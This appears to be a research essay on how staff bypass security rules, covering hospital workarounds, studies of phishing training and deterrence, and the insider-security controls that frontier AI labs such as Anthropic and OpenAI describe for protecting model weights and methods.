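Watching people at work can reveal what they forget or prefer not to admit in interviews. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, followed clinicians through their working day, and spoke to 19 specialists in computing and security. They concluded that workarounds were the norm. In most places nobody punished or even noticed them, and staff often taught them to newcomers as correct practice.

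Entire hospital units shared one password for a medical device and taped the password to it. Staff in some emergency departments wrote the supply room's lock code on its door so that colleagues who forgot it wouldn't be stuck outside. At one hospital, clinicians put Styrofoam cups over sensors to keep them from ending computer sessions when users walked away. At another, the most junior member of a medical team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard so that no session would time out.

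The time lost could be large. One doctor used a dictation system that timed out after five minutes and took a minute to log back in to. He estimated that logging back in took up almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day.

Hospitals struggled to keep access permissions in line with people's jobs. Trainee doctors, for example, moved to a new service every 30 days. If their access changed with each move, they could no longer open a former patient's record when a colleague asked for advice.

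These workarounds helped patients but could also harm them. Doctors sometimes ordered drugs for the wrong patient because a colleague had left a session open and they didn't notice whose record was on the screen. A technician used a doctor's PIN to create fake reports. Koppel and colleagues collected such examples without counting them, so their phrase "the norm" is a judgement, not a measured rate.

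### From the ward to the research lab

A researcher with a deadline rarely has as good a reason to break a rule as a nurse with a patient in danger. The nurse's colleagues and most of the public will approve of the shortcut. The pressure at a lab comes from money, ambition and competition, and may be easier to resist.

Problems with permissions apply most directly to AI labs. Researchers also move between projects, and their former teams still have questions about the code they wrote. Under need-to-know access, a researcher who has moved can no longer open that code, so a former teammate may paste it into a chat or lend a login. Urgency also applies in some situations. If a training run fails at night and thousands of chips sit idle, the engineer on call has a strong reason to use whatever login works. GitGuardian similarly observed that staff paste credentials into messages during urgent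 repairs.

Shared computers are less of a problem at a lab, where people generally have their own laptops. Most of the hospital workarounds also moved information between people in the same building, so they are better evidence of how controls fail than of how secrets reach outsiders.

Staff workarounds can make a lab's logs unreliable. At one large hospital, the thumbprint reader for death certificates could recognise only one doctor's thumbs, so that doctor signed every certificate, whoever had treated the patient. Shared logins have the same effect. If three engineers use a login that belongs to one of them, and each is equally likely to have copied a file, the log will show the wrong person two times out of three.

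### Herley's case for ignoring advice

Staff who skip a rule may have judged correctly that it isn't worth following. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) made this argument about the security advice that experts give to ordinary internet users, and suggested a test for such advice. If an attack costs each victim H, and a piece of advice lowers a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δp, the advice is worth Δp × H a year to the average user. It does more good than harm only if following it costs less than that.

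Advice about phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords, fails this test badly. Herley used an estimate that phishing caught 0.37 percent of users a year, and assumed that each victim spent 10 hours recovering. That averages 0.0037 × 600 minutes, or about 2.2 minutes per user per year. Someone who checks web addresses for one minute a day spends 365 minutes a year on it. Even if the checks worked perfectly, they would take about 164 times as much time as recovering from the attacks.

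Including the stolen money makes little difference, because Herley put American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. Banks usually refunded the victims, so the banks got most of the saving from users' work. Herley's title refers to externalities, the economic term for costs that one party imposes on another.

Herley also explained that experts and users see the same risk so differently because experts describe what happens to a victim, while users respond to the average case, and most of them are never victims. With a victim rate of 0.37 percent, the harm to a victim is about 270 times the average harm per user.

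He acknowledged that his data were limited because nobody knew how often most attacks succeeded. He also said that much security advice was beneficial in itself and that he wasn't encouraging anyone to ignore it. He wanted the people who write the advice to account for the time users spend following it, drop outdated rules and rank the rest by importance.

### When one leak could cost a billion dollars

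A lab, however, has far more to lose than 33 cents per person. Suppose a rule takes each of a lab's 3,000 staff one minute a day for 230 working days. That is 11,500 hours a year, or $2.3 million at $200 an hour. If the rule cuts the yearly chance of losing a $1 billion secret by one percentage point, it saves an average of $10 million a year. The lab should want the rule even though it would make no visible difference in most years. These figures are invented, but the rule would still pay for itself if it cut the chance by only a quarter of a percentage point.

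The objection is right about what the lab should want. But Herley's test still applies, since it works for a harm of any size, and the objection doesn't weaken his explanation of why people ignore rules. The researcher in this example gives up nearly four hours a year, while almost all of the benefit goes to her employer, and perhaps to the public if the secret is dangerous.

The rule will also seem pointless to her from experience. By the rough estimate given earlier, only about one violation in 57,000 exposes anything, so someone who broke one rule every working day would cause an exposure about once in 250 years. She could take shortcuts for her whole career without seeing any harm, even if the workforce as a whole leaks several times a year.

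A rule that does nothing to lower the chance of a leak isn't justified either, however valuable the secret. Herley's examples include forced password changes, which help only if a thief waits for weeks before using a stolen password. They can also do harm. A medical informatics officer told Koppel and colleagues that regular expiry made everyone write their passwords down. If people have a limited compliance budget, a useless rule also leaves them less effort for useful ones.

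### The excuses people give themselves

Many people who break a rule still believe in it, so they need a way to justify breaking it. Criminologists call these justifications "neutralisation techniques". Siponen and Vance (2010), in *Neutralization*, tested six of them on employees, using short stories about office life. In one story, a manager who wants to work while travelling copies a customer database with credit card numbers to an unencrypted memory stick, against company policy. Participants rated how likely they were to do the same and how far they agreed with statements that excused such violations.

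The table shows how strongly agreement with each kind of excuse correlated with a stated intention to break the rule. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together exactly, and 0 would mean that they had no such relationship.

| Excuse | Typical statement, paraphrased | Correlation with intention |
|---|---|---|
| Higher loyalty | It is all right if it gets the job done | 0.66 |
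| Necessity | It is all right under a tight deadline | 0.57 |
| Good record | My hard work makes up for an occasional violation | 0.55 |
| No injury | It is all right if it does no harm | 0.53 |
| Bad rule | It is less wrong if the policy is unreasonable | 0.45 |
| No responsibility | It is all right if I'm not sure what the policy is | 0.34 |

People who expected to be punished or to feel ashamed were somewhat less likely to say they would break the rule. These relationships with intention were weaker, at −0.28 for punishment and −0.26 for shame.

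The excuse about getting the job done ranked highest, which fits the interviews and the diary study. But someone who agrees that it is all right to break a policy to get a job done has nearly said that he would do so, so a high correlation between the two answers is not surprising. People may also adopt the excuse after they decide, to feel better about the decision. The answers were also about an imaginary colleague and did not record what people did. *Why do employees violate IS security policies?* (Vance, 2010) had a much larger sample, 1,423 people from seven organisations, but it also predicted intentions rather than behaviour.

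Before writing the stories, Siponen and Vance asked security specialists in Finland to name the most common and significant violations. The 54 who replied named unlocked computers most often, 24 times. They mentioned revealing confidential information to outsiders 13 times, almost as often as sharing passwords, at 14, but none of the stories was about loose talk. Few studies have examined how researchers excuse indiscreet conversations.

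Vestman (2020) examined how people explained their own violations at work and concluded that employees do not necessarily use these excuses. People may tick an excuse on a questionnaire they would never have thought of themselves.

The closest evidence on researchers comes from Soliman and Mohammadnazar (2022), in *New Insights into the Justifiability of Organizational Information Security Policy Noncompliance*. Between 2016 and 2018 they interviewed 18 staff of a large Nordic research university, including doctoral students and professors. Fourteen denied responsibility, and many of them had never seen the security policy or couldn't remember what it required. Thirteen criticised the policy, and 13 said their violations did no harm.

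Soliman and Mohammadnazar also identified three excuses that earlier studies had missed, each used by eight people. Some thought the policy existed only to protect the university in a legal dispute. Some trusted the rules they had worked out for themselves. Others said strict rules might suit the military or some other organisation but not a university, where the work was different. Researchers at AI labs could easily say the same, especially if they came from universities and were used to discussing unpublished results. However, much of the discussion concerned a ban on using work computers for personal matters, and a professor who sees no harm in reading the news at work might never copy confidential data to a private account.

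Soliman and Mohammadnazar warn against treating every justification as a fault to correct. They thought the ban on personal use might do this university more harm than good, in which case the staff who called it unreasonable were right. Likewise, a lab researcher who says she had no time to use the approved transfer system may be making an excuse, but her managers can't know that until they have timed the system themselves.

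## Which controls change behaviour

To reduce leaks from shortcuts, an employer can train staff, warn them, monitor them, punish them, block the risky action or supply a better tool. The most convincing tests of these controls assign staff to groups at random and record what they do afterwards, and the largest of these tests are about phishing. Bans and approved tools matter more for shadow IT, but the evidence for them is much weaker.

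### Warnings and training against phishing

Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails and show anyone who falls for one a web page that explains the mistake, a practice called embedded training. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) tested it at a large company whose businesses include logistics, finance and IT services. Over 15 months, 14,773 employees received up to eight fake emails each. Some saw a short warning above each email, some saw a detailed warning and some saw none. Separately, half of the employees got the training page after a mistake and half did not.

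A short warning cut dangerous actions, such as typing in a password, by two-thirds. Employees who saw no warning took 2,994 such actions, compared with 998 for those who saw the short warning and 893 for those who saw the detailed one. The extra detail made no significant difference. The training page seemed to do harm. Employees in the training half took 2,730 dangerous actions, 27 percent more than the 2,155 in the other half. In a later questionnaire, 43 percent of respondents who remembered the page said seeing it had made them feel safe. Some may have thought the company had just protected them from a real attack.

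The trial probably overstates how well warnings work in daily use. The company put them only on the fake emails, so every warning was correct. A real filter also flags legitimate emails, and people tend to ignore warnings that are usually wrong.

The largest trial of training took place at UC San Diego Health. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of fake phishing emails sent to more than 19,500 of its clinical and office staff. The medical centre randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group, which saw an error message that didn't mention phishing. Trained staff fell for the emails 1.7 percentage points less often on average than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. In the control group, fewer than 2 percent fell for a message about an Outlook password,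 but 31 percent fell for one about vacation policy.

More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and staff completed only 24 percent of them. People who had completed an interactive session were 19 percent less likely to fall for a later phishing email, but they chose to finish it, so they may already have been more careful. Static pages showed no such benefit, and people who completed several of them did worse.

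Ho and colleagues also looked at the annual security course that every employee has to take. Because people join at different times, some had just taken the course when a fake email arrived and others had taken it many months earlier. How recently they had taken it made no significant difference. That could mean that the course has no effect, or that its effect lasts all year. The first is more likely, since earlier studies found that gains on security quizzes disappear within a few months.

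*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) tested which part of embedded training helps, if any. The researchers randomly divided 4,554 employees of a company into nine groups and sent each person three fake emails over six weeks. Some people who fell for one received a "strike" email, which told them they had failed and warned of consequences but contained no training. People in the control group were not told when they failed. The table covers four of the groups and includes only people who fell for at least one email.

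| What people received after a failure | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Strike email | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The strike email worked at least as well as the training page, so the researchers concluded that training helps mainly by reminding people that phishing exists. That is plausible, but the threat may have helped too, since people who got the strike email clicked on significantly fewer later phishing links than people who got the training page.

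Promising people a box of chocolates for reporting a fake email did not reduce failures. Compulsory training after a second failure made no significant difference either, but only about 20 people in the analysed group had failed twice, so the trial could have missed anything but a very large effect.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) followed 19,341 university employees through 17 fake phishing campaigns between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked in one campaign clicked in the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for those who had not. Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the study had no untrained clickers for comparison. The researchers used statistical adjustments to separate the effect of clicking and seeing the page from lasting differences between people.

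Clicking and seeing the page raised the chance of clicking next time by an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The study concluded that most repeat clicking reflects differences between employees. At the top of that range, however, such differences would explain only about a third of the raw 10.8-point gap. At either end of the range, the typical page failed to make people more careful. Pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails did better.

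A review of security research, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), finds limited evidence that training has lasting effects. It also notes that counting how many people finished a course measures compliance with the training policy, not security awareness.

### From phishing to shortcuts

These results apply only partly to shortcuts, because phishing deceives people, while those who take shortcuts usually know what they are doing. Nobody wants to give a password to a thief, so a warning about phishing helps people do what they already want to do. They also lose nothing by ignoring a fake email, whereas an engineer who heeds a warning not to use her personal account still has to get the file to its recipient.

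Slips are more like phishing, because someone about to publish the wrong file would also welcome a warning. The large effect of email warnings therefore suggests that warnings could reduce slips too.

Training might do more against shortcuts than against phishing, because some people take shortcuts out of ignorance. The guards with the nuclear flashcards apparently did, and a short explanation might have stopped them. Phishing victims in the 2024 trial mostly lacked attention rather than knowledge, which helps explain why the content of the training added so little. But staff have to remember what they learn. Van Acken and colleagues report that the Dutch firm in their shadow IT study covered its acceptable-use policy in training for new employees, yet fewer than half of the people they interviewed were familiar with it.

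The workplaces also differ, and Lain and colleagues cautioned in their 2021 study that they did not know whether the results would hold at software companies. A phishing test also records every failure automatically, but an employer can't log a file that someone sends from a home computer.

In the San Diego study, the choice of phishing email changed the failure rate by up to 29 percentage points, while training changed it by less than two. This finding probably does carry over to shortcuts. If so, an employer will gain more by making shortcuts less tempting than by teaching people to resist them, which would also fit the idea of a limited compliance budget.

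### Penalties and stated intentions

Deterrence theory predicts that people break fewer rules when they expect punishment to be severe, certain and swift. *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) combined 10,547 observations from 35 studies. Compliance had a correlation of 0.29 with the perceived severity of formal punishment, 0.33 with its perceived certainty and 0.22 with its perceived swiftness. Perceived certainty statistically accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in compliance (0.33 squared).

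The correlation with severity of punishment was 0.40 where the violations were at least partly malicious and 0.24 where they were not. Someone who plans to steal confidential price data has probably thought about getting caught, but an employee rushing to finish a report may not think about punishment at all.

Trang and Brendel used only correlations and left out the effects of experiments, so breaking rules may lower people's expectations of punishment, rather than the reverse. Someone who has broken a rule every week for a year without trouble has learned that punishment is unlikely. A survey of such people would link low expectations of punishment with frequent violations, even if those expectations did not cause the first violation.

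Most of this research also relies on self-reported data. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior* lists 53 publications from a search covering 2000 to 2022, and 49 of them used no other kind. Many of those 49 asked what people intended to do, sometimes in an imaginary situation. The results conflict. Several studies found that the chance of detection mattered and the severity of punishment did not. A few found that people who expected harsher punishment were less willing to comply.

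Silic and colleagues (2017) found that formal punishment, informal sanctions such as colleagues' disapproval, and shame did not deter people from intending to use shadow IT. D'Arcy and Hovav (2009) found that training and monitoring had less influence on people who were good with computers, a group that includes almost everyone who trains AI models.

### Monitoring and recorded behaviour

Studies that record what staff do are rarer, and most of those in the deterrence literature concern "cyberloafing", the personal use of the internet at work. *The Impacts of Internet Monitoring on Employees' Cyberloafing and Organizational Citizenship Behavior* (Jiang, Siponen and colleagues, 2023) reports a field quasi-experiment, a comparison in a real workplace without full random assignment. Monitoring at first reduced personal browsing because staff worried about punishment and privacy, but the reduction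 had disappeared four months after the employer introduced it. Staff also became less willing to help in ways their jobs did not require, and they remained less willing to help the organisation.

That side effect could matter more for leaks than the browsing does. Employees can often choose whether to report their own mistakes or tell the security team that an official tool doesn't work. If monitoring reduces their goodwill, the employer may hear about fewer exposures and take longer to find out why staff are avoiding its tools.

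Reminders of the rules can also change recorded behaviour. *A longitudinal study to determine non-technical deterrence effects of severity and communication* used web logs to see how staff responded to reminders of their employer's internet policy. Non-work browsing fell by 12 percent after a mild reminder. About a year later, it fell by 33 percent after a sterner one, which told staff that the company was monitoring them and would penalise violations. Staff who read the second reminder had already seen the first, so the tougher wording may not explain the whole difference.

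Punishing actual offenders may also work for a while. Hensel and Kacprzak (2021), one of the 53 studies, found that it changed the behaviour of both the people punished and their colleagues. The change lasted until the data ended three months later, but the study had no control group.

These studies share two weaknesses as evidence about shortcuts. First, people can give up personal browsing without falling behind in their work, so it is probably easier to deter than a shortcut that helps them meet a deadline. Second, the logs can't show whether the browsing moved elsewhere. An employee who stops reading the news on a work laptop may read it on a phone instead, which would look like a success in the logs. If staff move research files to personal devices in the same way, the company is worse off than before.

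### Blocking credentials at upload

An automatic check does not rely on people remembering or caring about a rule. GitHub's Push Protection scans code as a developer uploads it and stops the upload if it recognises a credential. The developer can then remove the credential or override the block.

GitGuardian found that the number of leaked credentials per public repository had stayed "remarkably stable" over the past few years, and thinks Push Protection is probably part of the reason. This is weak evidence, because the rate would also have stayed flat if Push Protection did nothing and developers' habits had not changed. Push Protection made a difference only if the rate would otherwise have risen, which is possible because modern programs connect to more outside services and so need more keys.

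Keys from new companies get past Push Protection more easily because GitHub needs time to add protection for them, so figures for AI services allow a rough comparison. GitGuardian found about 1.28 million leaked credentials for AI services in 2025, 81 percent more than the year before, while the total for all services rose by 34 percent. The AI figure included 113,000 keys for the Chinese company DeepSeek. But use of AI services was also growing quickly, so leaks of their keys might have outpaced the rest even if GitHub had recognised every key format.

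A better test would count leaks of each company's keys before and after GitHub began to block them, and compare those counts with leaks from companies whose keys GitHub began to block later. If leaks of the blocked keys dropped right after the change while leaks of the keys not yet blocked kept rising, Push Protection would be the most likely cause. GitGuardian may already have much of the data, since it records which service a leaked key belongs to and when the leak occurred.

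Even a perfect check for known formats would miss many credentials. GitGuardian could not tie about 45 percent of the credentials it found in 2025 to a specific service. Many of these are ordinary passwords and other strings that software can't easily distinguish from harmless text.

Although the statistics are weak, there is good reason to expect the check to work, because a key that GitHub rejects does not appear there, whatever the developer intended. Most developers who upload a key do so by accident and have little reason to resist the check. But a developer who was using the repository to pass the key to a colleague may paste it into a chat message instead.

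### Bans and approved tools

Before-and-after evidence on bans is hard to find. Press reports about Samsung's chatbot ban describe the leaks that led to it, but not what the engineers used afterwards. The large Melbourne survey compared different companies at a single point in time, so it doesn't provide this evidence either.

A company that blocks a chatbot cannot tell from its network logs whether staff stopped using chatbots, found one that the filter did not recognise or switched to their phones. In each case, traffic from its network to the blocked site falls to almost nothing. The company could learn more by introducing the ban in randomly chosen offices first and asking staff in every office to keep an anonymous diary of the tools they use, including tools on their own devices.

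Glassman and colleagues (2015) came closest to comparing a block with a milder control. They studied records from an internet filter that could block a site, ask the employee to confirm the visit or limit use to a quota. According to the same summary of 53 studies, asking for confirmation reduced personal browsing most. This finding and the trial of email warnings suggest that a prompt at the moment of decision can change behaviour without blocking the action. A lab could use a similar prompt when someone is about to send a file outside the company.

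The evidence on approved tools is no stronger. Van Acken and colleagues describe a firm that had an internal app store, promoted its official tools, and regularly checked the software in use against a blocklist, emailing staff about violations. It also blocked phones that lacked its management software from connecting. Nearly two-thirds of respondents still used self-installed programs for client projects. Nobody measured how much unapproved software staff used before these controls, so the controls may have reduced that use a lot or not at all.

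An official tool that Lain and colleagues tested in their 2021 trial has a better record. They added a button to the company's email program for reporting suspicious messages. Employees kept using it at a steady rate for 15 months and sent in 7,191 emails that were not part of the test. IT staff had to check only about 1.5 of these a day by hand. Everyone in the trial had the button, so the trial doesn't show how many people would have reported emails without it. Employees also had few alternatives to the button, whereas a personal account may be a faster alternative to an official file-transfer system.

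The table ranks the controls by the quality of the evidence that they change behaviour, not by how well they work.

| Control | Best evidence | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings at the moment of risk | Randomised trial, 14,773 employees (Lain and colleagues) | About two-thirds fewer dangerous actions |
| Reminders after a mistake | Randomised trial, 4,554 employees (Lain and colleagues) | 14.0% fell for two emails, against 23.6% |
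| Embedded training | Randomised trials, the largest with over 19,500 employees (Ho and colleagues) | From slightly fewer failures to 27% more dangerous actions |
| Monitoring | Field quasi-experiment (Jiang and colleagues) | Less personal browsing at first, none of the reduction left after four months |
| Reminders of policy | Web logs before and after | 12% and 33% less non-work browsing |
| Penalties | 35 correlational studies, 10,547 observations (Trang and Brendel) | Correlations of about 0.3 with compliance |
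| Blocking credentials at upload | Trend on public GitHub without a control group (GitGuardian) | Stable rate per repository, cause uncertain |
| Bans and approved tools | Surveys and cases | Unknown |

### When a control backfires

A control can make an official channel safer and still cause more leaks overall if it drives enough work elsewhere. Suppose it cuts the leak rate in the official channel from *a* to *b*, but a share *q* of the work moves to a channel with a higher leak rate, *s*. If all the work was in the official channel before, the average leak rate was *a*. Afterwards it is (1 − *q*)*b* + *qs*. Leaks fall only if this is less than *a*, which means that

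*q* < (*a* − *b*) / (*s* − *b*).

For example, suppose a control halves the official rate from 2 to 1 leak per 10,000 tasks, and the unofficial channel leaks 11 times per 10,000. The break-even share is (2 − 1) / (11 − 1), or 10 percent. With these invented rates, a company that does 100,000 tasks a year could expect the following:

| Share of work that moves | Official leaks | Unofficial leaks | Total |
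|---|---|---|---|
| Before the control | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 5.5 | 15 |
| 10% | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| 20% | 8 | 22 | 30 |

If 20 percent of the work moves to a channel the company doesn't watch, total leaks will rise by half, and most of them will be in that channel. The company will see leaks in its official channel fall from 20 to 8 and may conclude that leaks have fallen by 60 percent.

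Surveys of shadow IT show that some work is usually already outside the official channel, contrary to the assumption that it all starts there. The control does not make that work safer, and the 10 percent limit applies only to the work still in the official channel. If 40 percent is already outside, the control backfires once another 6 percent of all the work moves.

The formula also treats every task as equally sensitive. Controls often slow down work on the most sensitive files the most, so people may be especially tempted to move those files. Each leak would then do more harm, and the share of work the company could tolerate losing would fall below 10 percent.

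None of the studies described here measured all four quantities. The phishing trials show how a control changes the failure rate in a channel the employer can watch, but *q* and *s* concern work it can't see. We can still guess which controls will displace the most work. A check that catches accidental uploads of keys should displace very little, because the developer never meant to publish them. A ban on a chatbot that saves someone an hour a day could easily displace more than 10 percent.

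By the same arithmetic, a good official tool can prevent as many leaks as a stricter control. Suppose that 20 percent of the 100,000 tasks are already in the unofficial channel. At the original rates, the company has 16 official leaks and 22 unofficial ones, for a total of 38. Halving the official rate would reduce the total to 30 if nobody moved to the unofficial channel. A new tool that brought half of the unofficial tasks back would reduce it to 29, even if the official channel became no safer.

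A new tool might not bring back that much. State Department staff kept using personal email after the official system improved, and habit was a common reason for shadow IT at the Dutch firm. A company may therefore do better to supply a tool before its staff find their own.

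## Controls at frontier labs and what they cost

A good control on shortcuts closes the convenient route and leaves staff another they can use without falling behind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all described some of their controls since the start of 2025, so outsiders can judge the controls on both counts, at least as the labs describe them. The labs have written much more about protecting model weights than about protecting methods or plans, and almost nothing about how long staff wait for permission.

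### RAND's five levels and what followed

The labs take much of their security vocabulary from RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defined five security levels by the strongest adversary that a lab's defences could probably stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (2026) added five matching levels for algorithmic secrets. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

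| Level | Adversary it should stop | Some measures added to protect methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection |
| 2 | A professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Informal need-to-know sharing, managed phones, exit procedures |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, no personal devices for research, software that watches for files leaving |
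| 4 | About 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's help | No AI coding assistants that run outside the lab, screening at exits, limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | About 1,000 specialists with several years and up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings, no remote work, living quarters on site |

The RAND scale measures attackers rather than the pressures on an employee with a deadline, but the team did consider the burden on staff. They expect levels 1 and 2 to affect staff little, level 3 to cause noticeable friction, and levels 4 and 5 to change how the whole organisation works. Their experts mostly agreed that strict measures were useful and expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense.

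Level 2 already requires a lab to keep weights only on servers, never on laptops. That rules out the most convenient route, taking a copy home. No such rule can work for methods, because researchers have to read, discuss and remember them.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses RAND's security levels as goals but does not commit the company to RAND's lists of measures. The April 2026 version added "Security Level 2+", which may include background checks for staff with sensitive access and a team dedicated to insider risk. Google DeepMind recommends this level for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It recommends level 3 once AI has substantially sped up AI development, and level 4 once a model can replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. These levels concern model weights, so outsiders can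 learn little from them about how the company protects its unpublished methods.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft standard for RAND's top security level, argues that data centres for frontier AI need "productivity-optimised" security standards.

### Need-to-know access at OpenAI

OpenAI's version of need-to-know access is called "tenting". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), summarising a Financial Times report, describes a system in which only people admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it. OpenAI used the system in 2024 for o1, its first reasoning model. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, the company began tightening security in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025.

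The staff who told Reuters about OpenAI's large shared code repository described much wider access. Both accounts can be true if the company used tents for a few important projects and left most of its code open to engineers.

Tenting reduces the number of people who can let a secret slip and limits what anyone can collect with a search or a borrowed login. It does not stop people inside the tent from talking, so a researcher who knows how o1 works can still explain it over dinner.

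Access limits also have to apply to software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a whole codebase may reveal restricted material to a user without permission to see it. The assistant would need the same limits as its user, which would make it less helpful.

At first, tenting at OpenAI gave staff no very workable way to get access to only what they needed. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. Working across teams became harder and development slowed. The same person said that OpenAI later gave more people access to the specific things they needed without giving them access to everything else. That was probably an improvement, since fewer people needed a favour from a colleague and nobody had to be given a whole project to get one part of it.

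Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that staff outside the o1 project had to keep quiet about it in shared office space or move their conversations elsewhere. The rule worked as intended if they moved to a meeting room, but OpenAI had less control over the conversation if they moved to a café or a private message thread. It is unclear from the published accounts which happened.

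### Limits on outbound data

Anthropic's most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the secure computing environments that hold its model weights. The company described it in May 2025, when it introduced a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the limit makes the large size of the weights an advantage for the defender. A thief has to send data out for so long, or so much faster than usual, that security staff have a good chance of noticing and blocking the transfer.

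Anthropic has not published its limit. With an invented limit of one megabyte per second, the transfers would take this long:

| What leaves | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A one-page description of a method | 3 kilobytes | 0.003 seconds |
| A training pipeline of 50,000 lines | About 2 megabytes | 2 seconds |
| The Claude Code source map | 59.8 megabytes | 1 minute |
| A trillion weights at four bits each | 0.5 terabytes | 6 days |
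| A trillion weights at two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 23 days |

A limit low enough to stop the one-page description would also stop almost all email. The control therefore protects weights well, including from an employee who wants a copy somewhere more convenient, but it does not protect short secrets. It would not have blocked the source map, because Anthropic published that file through a public software registry.

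Few people have an ordinary reason to move terabytes out of a secure environment, so the limit should seldom interfere with normal work. But a team that does need to move large files might start keeping working copies outside the environment to avoid the limit. Anthropic called its first version preliminary and did not report how often legitimate transfers reached the limit. Anthropic also found that setting up the limit required it to work out where its data was going, which should help it find routes that staff use without approval.

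OpenAI kept internal systems offline unless somebody approved a connection, according to the Financial Times (The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*). This helps protect short secrets, because an engineer on an offline machine can't paste code from it into an outside chatbot or sync a folder to a personal account. She can still photograph the screen or retype a few lines, and if approval takes a week, she has a reason to. Whether the policy encourages such workarounds therefore depends on how fast OpenAI approves connections, which it hasn't published.

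### Two people to open the weights

At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to model weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. Access ends automatically after a limited period (Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025)). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also includes approval by several people for sensitive actions, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

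This system blocks several shortcuts. A borrowed password does not work without the physical key, and a token left in a public repository should not give access to the weights by itself. Wiz found one company's leaked Hugging Face token, which gave access to about 1,000 private models. If that company had used a similar system, the token alone would probably not have been enough. The time limit also ends permissions that nobody remembers to withdraw.

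The official route is workable only if the second person answers quickly. Suppose a training run fails at 3 a.m. and leaves 10,000 chips idle at $2 an hour each. A 30-minute wait for approval costs $10,000, so the engineer will be tempted to keep a copy of the files where she needs no approval. Paying someone $200 an hour to approve requests around the clock would cost $4,800 a day, which the lab would recover by avoiding one such wait every two days. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a lab can often make a strict control tolerable by spending money on it.

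Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover the risk from "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. This definition depends on access rather than skill or motive, so it includes an honest engineer in a hurry as well as a spy. Two-person approval and the limit on outbound data still make it harder for such an engineer to copy the weights carelessly.

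### Managed laptops and monitoring

Anthropic also allows only programs on an approved list to run on its computers. Such a list would have blocked the unapproved programs that many staff had installed at the Dutch firm studied by van Acken and colleagues. It would not have affected websites, which run inside an approved browser, or personal phones.

A list of approved software may be harder to work with at a lab than at a consulting firm, because researchers constantly try new tools and write new programs. They need either a fast way to get software approved or a separate environment for experiments. Anthropic's account does not include approval times.

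RAND's security levels close more of these gaps. Level 2 adds approved lists for browser extensions, and level 3 restricts copying and screen capture and forbids personal devices for AI research. Level 4 bans externally hosted AI coding assistants. That ban would be very unpopular at most companies, but a frontier lab can give staff a tool that is about as good, or better, by running its own model on its own machines.

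With monitoring, a lab leaves shortcuts available and tries to spot the people who use them. Anthropic collects security logs in one place, generates alerts for unusual activity and sets up decoy systems that no honest user has a reason to access. This can shorten an exposure and takes little of the staff's time, but the company can only monitor its own systems. A researcher who knows that software scans the work chat may discuss a result on a private app instead.

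In May 2025, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, just above the 5 percent minimum the company had expected to need.

### Which known leaks the controls would have stopped

The table compares these controls with earlier cases. The comparison assumes that the lab applied each control where the leak happened, which was often untrue.

| Leak | Most useful control | Likely effect |
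|---|---|---|
| xAI staff member's key on GitHub | Need-to-know access | The key still leaks but opens fewer models |
| Anthropic's website drafts | A second person's approval before files become public | Probably prevented, but slow for every image |
| Claude Code source map | A second person's approval before release | Perhaps prevented, though an automatic check is more reliable |
| Scale AI's public documents | Need-to-know access through named accounts | Prevented, at the cost of managing thousands of accounts |
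| Token for about 1,000 private models | Two-person approval and a limit on outbound data | Probably prevented or slowed |
| A method told over dinner | Need-to-know access | Fewer people can tell it |

Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections ten months before its two exposures in March 2026. It designed them for model weights, which neither exposure involved, so the exposures do not mean that the protections failed. The company had also introduced extra reviews of code changes, but described them as applying to repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. It wrote that these reviews did not significantly slow its engineers, partly because Claude helped check routine changes, but gave no measurements.

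The labs' most detailed controls thus protect model weights, the kind of secret that seems to leak least often through staff shortcuts. This may be partly because the controls work. Weights are also easier to guard than ideas, and leaking a model that helps people build weapons could do far more damage than leaking a product announcement early.

### OpenAI's changes in 2026

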